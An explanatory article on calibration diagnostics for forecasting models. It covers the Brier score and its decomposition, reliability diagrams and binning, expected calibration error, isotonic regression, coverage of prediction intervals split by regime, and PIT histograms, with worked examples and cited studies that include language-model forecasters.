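# Calibration diagnostics for deployed forecasting models: calibration curves, interval coverage and residuals by group

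## What an average error leaves out

A forecasting model predicts future outcomes, such as tomorrow's electricity price or whether it will rain on Saturday. Many models also give a probability or a range to show how uncertain the prediction is. Calibration diagnostics compare those probabilities and ranges with the actual outcomes. They are needed because a model's average error can stay low even when its stated uncertainty is wrong for some cases.

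Three diagnostics are in common use. A calibration curve plots how often events happened against the probabilities the model gave them. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the model's predicted ranges. Residuals by group are the model's errors broken down by category, such as region or product. Meteorologists developed much of the methodology, and economists and statisticians added to it.

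### Forecasts, residuals and scores

A point forecast is a single number, such as 120 admissions. A probability forecast attaches a probability to an event, such as a 30% chance of rain. A forecast distribution gives the probability of every range of values the outcome could take. A prediction interval is a pair of limits that should contain the outcome with a specified probability, called its nominal level, so 90% intervals should contain nine outcomes in ten. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the mean. In practice, intervals tend to be too narrow, as Chatfield warned in *Prediction Intervals* (1998), because models often forecast new data less accurately than their fit to old data suggests.

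The residual is the outcome y minus the point forecast ŷ, or e = y − ŷ. If the model forecast 120 admissions and 131 patients came, the residual is +11. A positive residual means that the forecast was too low. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook (*3.4 Evaluating forecast accuracy*) uses "residual" only for errors on the training data and calls errors on new data "forecast errors". For a model in use, only errors on new data matter, and much of the calibration literature calls those residuals too.

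The two most commonly reported averages of the residuals are the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the mean of |e|, and the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the mean of e². The RMSE gives more weight to large errors. Four residuals of +1, −1, +1 and −1 have an MAE of 1 and an RMSE of 1. Three perfect forecasts and one residual of +2 have an MAE of 0.5 but the same RMSE. The best forecast also depends on the measure. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, note that the mean of the forecast distribution minimises the expected squared error and the median minimises the expected absolute error. Neither formula includes the interval or the stated probability, so faults in those do not affect the MAE or RMSE.

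For forecasts of events, the Brier score takes the stated probability into account. It is the mean of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every score. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale, or 0.095 on the scale now common.

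Brier worried that forecasters learn to manipulate their verification scores by stating something other than what they think. The squared penalty removes the incentive to do so. Suppose the true probability is q and the forecaster states p. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p = q. Statisticians call a penalty proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probabilities. But an average Brier score combines two kinds of improvement. It improves when the probabilities match the frequencies better, and also when the forecasts better distinguish wet days from dry ones. Separating the two requires decomposing the score.

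### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and the frequencies that follow. For example, if rain forecasts are calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are. Narrow intervals are sharp, and so are event probabilities close to 0 or 1. Sharpness can be measured from the forecasts alone, while measuring calibration also requires the outcomes.

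A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell rainy days from dry ones. Rain fell on three of Brier's ten occasions, so someone with no skill who knew that figure could have said 0.3 every time and been perfectly calibrated. Those forecasts would score 0.42 on Brier's scale, more than twice the score of the real ones. A builder choosing a dry day to pour concrete would learn nothing from them, since every day has the same number. Brier noted that good agreement with frequencies does not show how useful forecasts are, and that the most useful ones are generally near 0 or 1.

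Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, built the same case for numeric forecasts. At each of 10,000 steps, their simulation draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One can think of μ as the current state of the atmosphere. The ideal forecaster sees μ and issues the correct distribution. The "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes, and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%. Coverage gives no reason to prefer either forecaster, but the ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 against 4.65. Gneiting and colleagues recommend seeking the sharpest forecasts subject to calibration.

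Forecasting methods used in practice are seldom best on every measure. The same paper compares three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. The persistence method repeats the latest reading. The autoregressive method extrapolates from the site's recent history. The regime-switching method adds readings from two other sites and fits a separate model to each atmospheric regime.

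| Method | MAE (m/s) | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width of 90% intervals (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.61 | 89.2% | 7.51 |
| Autoregressive | 1.53 | 90.4% | 6.55 |
| Regime-switching | 1.34 | 88.4% | 5.31 |

Gneiting and colleagues ranked the regime-switching method first, even though its coverage is the furthest from 90%. A buyer who looked only at the coverage column would pick the autoregressive method, whose 50% intervals covered 55.6% of outcomes. Similarly, *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) found no single model that was best at both point accuracy and interval calibration.

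### A calm regime and a volatile one

Pooled coverage ignores interval width, but a worse weakness is that it can match the stated level overall while being wrong in every group. A regime is a state of the world in which the relation between inputs and outcomes stays roughly stable. In an invented example, a calm regime holds for 80% of cases and a volatile one for the other 20%. Model A uses a forecast standard deviation of 1 in both regimes, so its 90% interval is always ±1.645 around its point forecast. Its residuals are normal with mean zero in both regimes, but their true standard deviation is 0.80 in the calm regime and 1.72 in the volatile one.

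In the calm regime the limits lie 1.645/0.80 = 2.06 true standard deviations out, and a normal distribution has 96% of its probability within that distance of its mean. In the volatile regime they lie only 1.645/1.72 = 0.96 true standard deviations out, so they contain 66% of the probability. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 66%, or 90%. The RMSE is √(0.8 × 0.80² + 0.2 × 1.72²) = 1.05, close to the model's predicted standard deviation of 1.

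Model B has the same interval, and its residuals have a standard deviation of 1.05 in both regimes, so the interval's limits are always 1.57 standard deviations from its center.

| | Calm (80% of cases) | Volatile (20% of cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: RMSE | 0.80 | 1.72 | 1.05 |
| Model A: coverage | 96% | 66% | 90% |
| Model B: RMSE | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Model B: coverage | 88% | 88% | 88% |

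Model A is better on the last column alone. It has the same RMSE as model B, better coverage and a lower MAE (0.79 against 0.84), although an interval score, which penalises width and the size of each miss, would favour B. Out of 1,000 forecasts, model A's intervals miss about 32 times in 800 calm cases and 68 times in 200 volatile ones. In volatile periods they miss about one time in three, while people who rely on them expect one in ten.

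B's fault is also easier to repair than A's. Widening all of B's intervals by 5% brings its coverage to 90% in both regimes. No single multiplier can do that for A, because it needs ±1.32 in the calm regime and ±2.83 in the volatile one, and ±2.83 would cover nearly all calm cases. Using a separate width for each regime would also make A's intervals slightly sharper, meaning narrower on average, than its current uniform interval.

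Finance has an example close to model A. Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, forecast the next day's gap between high and low prices for 11 exchange-traded funds on 3,520 trading days from 2012 to 2025. They adjusted the width of their 90% intervals using the 250 most recent residuals. Coverage was 90.0% overall, but only 75.8% on the 156 days that followed a reading of 30 or more on the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility. Those days made up only 4% of the total, and coverage on the rest was 90.7%, so the shortfall moved the overall figure by less than one percentage point. Results for a set of 50 large stocks were almost the same.

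This also happens outside rare crises. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, tested three large pretrained forecasting models, Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM. Their intervals often had close to the right coverage over a whole series, but on daily bike rentals, coverage of the 80% intervals rose and fell with the seasons and dropped below 60% in some stretches.

### The standard error of a share

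Interpreting a figure such as 88% or 66% requires knowing how far chance could have moved it. If each outcome falls inside its interval with probability p, independently of the others, the share of n outcomes that fall inside has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.9 and n = 1,000, this is 0.0095, or about one percentage point. If a model's true coverage is 90%, the observed share will therefore be within two standard errors of 90%, between 88.1% and 91.9%, about 95% of the time.

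If an alarm is set at those two limits and each sample has 1,000 cases, model B from the example will trigger it in a little under half of samples, because B's true coverage of 88.3% is near the lower limit. Model A will trigger it in about one sample in twenty, the same rate as a model with no fault.

Counting the volatile cases separately reverses this. With 200 of them, the standard error is 2.1 points, and coverage of 66% is 11 standard errors below 90%. Even 20 volatile cases, with a standard error of 6.7 points, would probably be enough to raise suspicion. But a milder fault would go undetected with 20 cases, because coverage of 80% is only 1.5 standard errors below 90%. Every split of the data reduces precision, and a group with a quarter of the cases has twice the standard error.

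The formula also assumes that forecasts are independent, which is rarely true of forecasts made on successive days. Volatile days come in clusters, so a single cause can produce five misses in one week. Han and Lin therefore resampled their data in blocks of 20 consecutive trading days. The gap in coverage between stressed and other days was 14.9 points, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 27.8. The interval excludes zero, but its margin is about 12 points either way, compared with about 7 if the 156 stressed days were treated as independent.

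### What each diagnostic holds fixed

The three diagnostics condition on different things, where conditioning on something means looking only at cases that share it. A calibration curve conditions on the stated probability, showing, for example, how many of the events that the model gave a 5% chance happened. A coverage count takes each interval as given and records whether the outcome fell inside it. Residuals by segment condition on a segment, which is a group of forecasts defined by recorded information such as region, product or how far ahead the forecast was made.

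Model A can pass all three diagnostics. It always gives a 5% chance that the outcome will exceed the upper limit of the interval. This happens in 2% of calm cases and 17% of volatile ones, which averages to 5% over all cases, so the point on the calibration curve is where it should be. Pooled coverage is right, as the table showed. The average residual is zero in each regime because the forecasts are too low as often as they are too high. Computing coverage or the RMSE separately for each regime reveals the problem.

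Other faults appear in the average residual but not in pooled coverage. Suppose a model's forecasts are 1 too low on average, its residuals have a standard deviation of 1, and its interval is the forecast ±2.28. Coverage is then 90%, but nearly every outcome outside the interval lies above it.

Splitting results by regime requires knowing the regime, and a segment of the data need not match one. The VIX reading in the finance study was available the day before, so anyone running the model could have sorted the days as they came. *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) reports an 80% interval that covered 81.2% of prices overall but 64.0% of those below 1,000 rupees per megawatt-hour. That low-price group can't be identified when the forecast is issued, because it depends on the price that materialised. Even a perfectly calibrated model can score badly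 on such a group, because selecting unusually low outcomes tends to select cases in which the outcome fell below the interval.

A model can also get worse in use because the mix of regimes changes. This is one kind of drift, which is a change after deployment in the data a model receives or in how inputs relate to outcomes. In the example, if volatile cases rise from 20% to 40% of the total and neither regime changes, model A's overall coverage falls from 90% to 84%, while model B's stays at 88%.

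A change in the rules can do more damage. *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026) followed forecasts of university intake through a reform. Nominal 90% intervals calibrated on 2024 data covered 89.3% of outcomes in 2024 and 74.6% in 2025. The mean absolute error rose by 63% between the two years, while the intervals, whose width depended on how volatile admissions had recently looked, became 22% narrower.

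## Calibration curves for forecasts of events

Calibration curves, also called reliability diagrams, apply to outcomes that either happen or don't, such as rain or a loan default. Numeric forecasts need related checks that use the whole forecast distribution. If a model outputs only round figures such as 10% or 20%, analysts can simply plot the share of cases in which the event happened for each figure. But most models produce probabilities such as 0.3127 that rarely recur, so analysts usually group similar forecasts.

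### Binning and counting

The usual method divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ranges called bins, often ten of equal width. Each bin gives one point, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal, where the two are equal.

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, illustrate the method with 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck tabulated in 1920.

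| Stated probability of rain | Forecasts | Times it rained | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19% | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 40–49% | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 50–59% | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| 60–69% | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| 70–79% | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 80–89% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Silva Filho and colleagues place each forecast at the middle of its bin and find that most of the forecasts were slightly too low. In the 40–49% bin, for example, it rained 53% of the time. When they merge the bins into five, the higher forecasts look about ten points too low. With two bins, forecasts below 50% look almost perfect, averaging 28% when it rained 29% of the time. The rest average 65%, but it rained 73% of the time.

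Wider bins lose detail but make each point more precise. The observed frequency in the 40–49% bin, which has 15 forecasts, has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so a gap of 8 points there could easily be due to chance. Combining all 37 forecasts of 50% or more reduces the standard error to 8 points, but the gap is also about 8 points, so Hallenbeck's forecasts may have been perfectly calibrated.

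Bins with few forecasts often show the most striking deviations, so many calibration curves come with a histogram of the forecasts. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) plots 178 contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market whose prices serve as probabilities. The ten bins hold between 2 and 50 contracts each, and most of the striking deviations are in the small ones. Pooling the six bins at or below 55% gives a steadier result: the prices implied 60 events among 160 contracts, and 50 occurred. This is consistent with the well-known tendency of betting markets to overprice unlikely outcomes, but the standard error of the count is about six, and the paper concludes that the sample is too small to establish the bias.

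### Bias, overconfidence and underconfidence

If a model is biased, its whole curve lies above the diagonal when the stated probabilities are too low and below it when they are too high. EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death in heart surgery, became biased as patients and surgical practice changed. Its predicted mortality was eventually more than double actual mortality (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024, *Perioperative risk scores*).

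An overconfident model states probabilities that are too extreme. Events it calls unlikely happen more often than stated, and events it calls likely happen less often, so its curve is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it. An underconfident model states probabilities that are too close to the middle, so its curve is steeper than the diagonal. Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reading the plot horizontally rather than vertically, because the modeller can change the stated probabilities but not the observed frequencies. For an underconfident model, the points on the right lie above the diagonal, and raising their stated probabilities corrects this by moving them further right.

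Bias and overconfidence can occur together. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested language models on whether late-stage cancer trials would reach completion. Every model was biased low, with average forecasts of 66% to 71%, while 75% of the trials were completed. DeepSeek was also overconfident, giving a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from forecasting the overall completion rate for every trial. Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities using past outcomes, without retraining the model. One form, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped logistic curve to those outcomes and replaces each probability with the height of the curve. It reduced DeepSeek's Brier score to 0.148.

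Two numbers, the calibration intercept and slope, summarise these shapes. They come from a regression on log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)):

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the stated probability

A calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0.5, the true odds are e^0.5, or 1.65, times the stated odds. Events forecast at 10% then happen 15% of the time, and events forecast at 50% happen 62% of the time. The slope is the power to which the stated odds are raised. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, the forecasts are overconfident: events forecast at 90% (odds of 9) happen 75% of the time (odds of 3), and events forecast at 10% happen 25% of the time. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 2, the forecasts are underconfident, and events forecast at 75% happen 90% of the time.

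When the intercept and slope are estimated together, the intercept measures bias only at a forecast probability of 50%. To measure overall bias, medical statisticians set the slope to 1 and estimate only the intercept, which they call calibration-in-the-large. A positive value means events were more frequent than the model predicted.

The slope is useful for comparing versions of a model. POSSUM, a surgical risk score from 1991, had a slope of 0.86 across ten studies that Bedford and colleagues cite, and a later version with different weights on the same variables had a slope of 1.03. But a slope near 1 doesn't rule out bias, and an intercept and slope can't describe a curve that bends several times. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) point out in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that correcting the intercept can make the average forecast equal the overall event rate without making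 the individual probabilities right. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, like DeepSeek's, have infinite log-odds, so an analyst has to cap them before estimating a slope.

### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. If bin k holds n_k of the n forecasts, with average stated probability p_k and observed frequency f_k, then

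ECE = Σ (n_k/n) × |f_k − p_k|

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of language models on prediction-market questions, defines the ECE for groups of forecasts with exactly the same stated probability, but notes that exact repeats are rare in practice. Calculating the ECE therefore usually requires choosing bins, and the result depends on the choice. For Hallenbeck's forecasts, the ECE is 0.049 with either ten or five bins and 0.032 with two. Merging bins can never raise the ECE, because gaps in the same direction add up and gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. If each forecast has its own bin, the observed frequency in each bin is 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated model that always states 50% has an ECE of 0.5.

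Chance also raises the ECE, because taking absolute values makes every random deviation positive. In a bin of 20 events that each have a true probability of 50%, the observed frequency will differ from 50% by about 9 percentage points on average. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should therefore expect an ECE of about 0.09 from such bins. ECEs from samples of different sizes, or with different bins, aren't comparable without estimating how much of each is due to chance.

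### Nine, ten or eleven bins

A small change in the number of bins can greatly change a calibration curve. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) studied day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. One set of 86 forecasts came from a statistically corrected version of the European weather centre's ensemble, a group of 52 simulations of the same weather. They plotted this set with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three curves look drastically different. The ten-bin curve has a sharp upward spike at about 25%, which they attribute to a sparsely filled bin.

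With 86 forecasts and ten bins, the average bin has fewer than nine cases, and some have far fewer. Moving from ten bins to nine shifts a boundary from 20% to 22.2%, so any forecast between those values moves to a different bin. If it rained in two of a bin's four cases, losing one of the rainy days lowers the bin's frequency of rain from 50% to 33%. An analyst who tries several settings could unintentionally pick the one that makes the model look best.

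With a fixed number of bins, a calibration curve generally stays biased however large the sample, because each point averages over a range of stated probabilities. The number of bins therefore has to grow with the sample, but Dimitriadis and colleagues found that practitioners had not adopted the existing rules for choosing it.

### Pooling adjacent violators

Isotonic regression uses the data to determine the bins, by fitting the best curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. A short procedure called pooling adjacent violators finds this curve. It sorts the cases by stated probability and starts with each outcome as its own estimate. Whenever an estimate is lower than the one before it, the procedure merges the two groups and gives them the average of their outcomes. It stops when no estimate is lower than the one before it.

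Six invented cases are enough to show the steps.

| Stated probability | Outcome | After first merger | Final curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outcomes first fall between the second and third cases, from 1 to 0, so these cases merge and each gets their average, 1/2. The fourth case has an outcome of 0, which is below 1/2, so it joins them and the average becomes 1/3. The values don't fall after that. The flat stretch from 0.2 to 0.5 is in effect a bin, and the event occurred in 1/3 of its cases.

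In Niamey, the uncorrected ensemble's calibration curve has two long flat stretches. It rained on 12.5% of the days when between 17% and 38% of simulations had rain, and on 48.1% of the days when between 40% and 81% did. Within each range, rain was not detectably more frequent when more simulations had rain.

On the same data, no other rising curve has a lower Brier score than the one fitted by isotonic regression, and the same holds for every other proper score. The method has no settings to choose, so two analysts with the same forecasts and outcomes will get the same curve. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, it was closer to the true calibration curve than binned curves were at every sample size they tried. It still needs a lot of data. For forecasts that can take any value, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as many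 cases. If the model issues only a few distinct probabilities, halving the error takes four times as many.

Isotonic regression makes the mild assumption that the curve never falls. Dimitriadis and colleagues argue that practitioners already routinely dismiss falling stretches as artifacts. That is reasonable for a weather model, but a deployed model can have a real dip. For instance, if a faulty sensor caused most of a model's 60% forecasts, events might be less frequent after 60% forecasts than after 50% forecasts, and isotonic regression would flatten the dip into a horizontal line. A binned plot with plenty of cases per bin would show the dip.

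### Splitting the Brier score

The recalibrated probabilities also make it possible to separate the two kinds of improvement that a Brier score combines. The classic version is Murphy's from 1973. Suppose a model states the probability z for a group of cases, and the event happens in a share f of them. The group's mean squared error is (z − f)² + f(1 − f), by the same algebra that shows the Brier score to be proper. The first term, averaged over all cases, is the miscalibration. The average of the second term equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the average of (f − ȳ)², where ȳ is the overall frequency of the event. So

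Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination, the average of (f − ȳ)², is high when the forecasts separate cases with different event rates. Uncertainty, ȳ(1 − ȳ), is the score from always forecasting the overall frequency, so it doesn't depend on the model.

Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score is exact only if all the forecasts in a bin state the same probability, which isn't true of most bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid the problem by also computing Brier scores for the isotonic curve's recalibrated probabilities and for the constant forecast ȳ. Miscalibration is the original forecasts' score minus the recalibrated score, and discrimination is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated score.

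For the six cases, the squared errors of the original forecasts are 0.01, 0.64, 0.09, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.198. The recalibrated probabilities differ from the outcomes only in the pooled group, where the squared errors are 4/9, 1/9 and 1/9, so the mean over all six cases is 0.111. Half of the cases were events, so the constant forecast is 0.5 and scores 0.25. Miscalibration is therefore 0.198 − 0.111 = 0.087, and discrimination is 0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139. As a check, 0.087 − 0.139 + 0.25 = 0.198.

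About half of the 0.087 is the average squared distance between the curve and the diagonal. The rest comes from the pooled group, where the only event had the lowest of the three forecasts. Isotonic regression removes that wrong ordering, and the gain counts as corrected miscalibration.

But six cases provide almost no evidence about whether this model is miscalibrated. If its stated probabilities were exactly right, its expected Brier score would be the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.185. The actual score of 0.198 is barely higher. The miscalibration estimate of 0.087 is so large because the procedure fits and scores the curve on the same six outcomes. It changes the stated 0.6 and 0.8 to 1 because both events happened, which no forecaster could have known in advance. The recalibrated score of 0.111 is better than someone who knew the true probabilities could expect. This overfitting shrinks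 as the number of cases grows. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend fitting the recalibration on one part of the data and measuring the miscalibration on another.

The Niamey forecasts are a more realistic use of the decomposition, although 86 cases still leave some overfitting.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
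| Corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Local climate record | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The uncorrected ensemble did worse than a constant forecast, which would have scored 0.244. Its poor score came from miscalibration. The ensemble still contained useful information, because it discriminated better than the corrected version. The statistical model was best on every component.

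A model beats a constant forecast only if its discrimination exceeds its miscalibration. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models questions from Polymarket without search tools. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onward, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for the constant. Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, scored worse than the constant, at 0.234, because its miscalibration exceeded its discrimination.

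### Consistency bands and confidence bands

A consistency band shows how far a calibrated model's curve could stray from the diagonal by chance. To construct one, an analyst simulates many sets of outcomes from the stated probabilities, so that a 30% forecast produces an event 30% of the time, and computes the isotonic curve for each set. The middle 90% of the curves' values at each stated probability form a band around the diagonal. Where the actual curve falls outside this band, chance is a poor explanation for its deviation from the diagonal.

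In the six-case example, the curve equals 1 at a stated probability of 0.8 whenever the last simulated outcome is an event, which happens in 80% of simulations. The observed value of 1 is therefore well inside the band, even though it is 0.2 above the diagonal.

A confidence band shows where the true curve is likely to be. It is drawn around the estimated curve, using outcomes simulated from the recalibrated probabilities instead of the original ones. Testing whether a model is calibrated requires a consistency band, but a confidence band is more useful for deciding how much to correct the model. For both kinds of band, the 90% level applies at each stated probability separately, so a calibrated model's curve will leave a 90% consistency band somewhere more than 10% of the time.

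In simulations with independent cases, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the bands had roughly the right coverage or slightly more. Both kinds of band require cases to be independent or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive days in one rainy season may not meet that condition, and neither may twenty questions about the same election. If they don't, the curve will vary more than the band indicates, and a calibrated model will appear to fail too often. Exchangeability also fails if a deployed model's calibration changes partway through the sample, and the curve then averages the old and new relationships between forecasts and outcomes. Recomputing the curve as outcomes arrive can separate the two, but each curve then uses fewer cases.

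### Language models at the World Cup

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four language models to forecast all 104 matches of the tournament, which ran from 11 June to 19 July. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok in its Expert Mode. About a day before each match, they searched the web and gave probabilities for a win by either team or a draw after 90 minutes. The calibration curves cover only the result to which each model gave the highest probability in each match.

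All four models were underconfident, with curves above the diagonal. Their top picks were right in 65% to 68% of matches, more often than their stated probabilities implied. With ten bins, the ECE was 0.068 for Gemini, 0.097 for Grok, 0.111 for GPT-5.5 and 0.116 for Claude.

Those ECEs are weaker evidence of miscalibration than they look, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of about 0.09 if its top picks were spread evenly over six of the ten bins. The direction of the errors is stronger evidence. When every point lies above the diagonal, the ECE equals the difference between the share of correct picks and the average stated probability. With 104 matches, that difference has a standard error of just under 5 points. Claude's difference is about 2.5 standard errors and Gemini's is about 1.5.

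The four curves also can't be treated as separate findings, because the models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches and their probabilities closely followed the betting odds. The odds were underconfident too. Teams that the market gave about a 62% chance won 78% of the time, although the heaviest favourites won about as often as expected. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the tournament having slightly fewer upsets than the odds implied. A single tournament can't show whether the models are generally underconfident or whether favourites happened to win more often than usual. In contrast, Nel (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, found leading models overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi.

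Gemini had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score of the four models. The ECE used only the probability of the top pick, while the Brier score used the probabilities of all three outcomes. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that calibration of the top pick is a much weaker property than calibration of every stated probability. A model could be well calibrated on its top picks and still assign draws the wrong share of the remaining probability.

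### Opposite errors at the same stated probability

A calibration curve can miss errors that cancel out, as model A's did, even with unlimited data. Suppose a hospital's model gives many patients a 30% risk of readmission. Half are surgical patients, of whom 20% return, and half are medical patients, of whom 40% return. Overall, 30% return, so the point lies on the diagonal. If a follow-up visit is worthwhile only for patients with a risk above 35%, the hospital will skip it for all of these patients, including the medical patients, whose 40% risk justifies a visit.

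Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call this kind of error grouping loss and give it its own term in their decomposition of the expected Brier score. If S is the stated probability, C is the frequency of events among all cases with that stated probability, and Q is the true probability given all the model's inputs, the expected score is the sum of the averages of (S − C)², (C − Q)² and Q(1 − Q). If the type of patient is the only input that matters, the readmission forecasts have an expected score of 0.21, made up of 0 for miscalibration, 0.01 for grouping loss and 0.20 that no use of those inputs could remove. An error of 10 percentage points for every patient adds only 0.01 to the score, so it is also hard to detect from the average score.

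In their own, more extreme example, half of the cases have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, but the model always predicts 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its score of 0.25 includes a grouping loss of 0.16.

Recalibration can't help in either example, because cases with the same forecast all get the same new forecast. The hospital's model would have to use the type of patient, or something related to it, to tell the groups apart. An analyst who has recorded the type can find the problem by drawing a separate curve for each group, if the groups are large enough. But if the analyst checks many groups, some will look miscalibrated by chance.

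A change in the mix of patients, like the one that lowered model A's coverage, would stop the errors from cancelling out. If four-fifths of the patients with a stated risk of 30% were medical patients, 36% of the group would return and the point would move off the diagonal.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that calibration slopes on two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, varied with the subject of the question, the time left until the outcome and the size of the trades. Prices on political questions were often too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a simple five-part model accounted for 87% of the variation in slopes between groups, and for 72% when it predicted each group from the others. The paper advises against reading a price as a probability without considering the type of question.

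## Calibration checks for numeric forecasts

Analysts commonly check numeric forecasts by recording where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution, which gives one number per forecast whatever the units or scale. A less common method is to choose a threshold, such as 130 hospital admissions, and draw a calibration curve for whether the outcome exceeds it, but every threshold needs its own curve.

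### PIT values

If F(x) is the forecast's stated probability that the outcome will be at most x, and the outcome is y, the probability integral transform (PIT) value is F(y). Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's admissions is a normal distribution with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10, and 131 patients are admitted. The outcome is 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution has 86% of its probability below that point, so the PIT value is 0.86.

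If the forecast distributions are correct, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A PIT value is at most 0.3 exactly when the outcome is at or below the forecast's 30% quantile, the value that the outcome has a 30% chance of not exceeding according to the forecast. With correct forecasts this happens 30% of the time, and the same argument applies at every other level. Statisticians call forecasts with evenly spread PIT values probabilistically calibrated. Their intervals also have the right coverage, because a 90% interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile contains the outcome whenever the PIT value is between 0.05 and 0.95.

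The PIT needs an adjustment when outcomes often take exactly the same value. If a forecast gives a 60% chance of no rain, F(0) is 0.6, so with that forecast every dry day would have a PIT value of 0.6 and no day would have a lower one. The standard solution is to draw the PIT value at random from the range that the outcome occupies, which for a dry day is 0 to 0.6. The general formula is F(y−) + V × (F(y) − F(y−)), where F(y−) is the stated probability of an outcome below y and V is a random number between 0 and 1. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2015) also uses this method.

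Weather centres that forecast with an ensemble use the outcome's rank among the simulations instead of its PIT value. They read a histogram of these ranks the same way as a PIT histogram.

### U-shaped, humped and sloping histograms

Gneiting and colleagues suggest 10 or 20 bins for a PIT histogram. With ten bins, each should hold about 10% of the values. The table shows what happens when normal forecasts have a single fault.

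| Forecast distribution | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.6 | PIT above 0.9 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Too narrow (true standard deviation 1.5 times the stated one) | 20% | 13% | 20% | U |
| Too wide (stated standard deviation 1.5 times the true one) | 3% | 30% | 3% | Hump |
| Too low by half a standard deviation | 4% | 18% | 22% | Rising slope |

Forecast distributions that are too narrow leave too many outcomes in their tails, and those that are too wide leave too few. When forecasts are too low, residuals are mostly positive and PIT values pile up on the right. Forecasts that are too high produce the opposite pattern.

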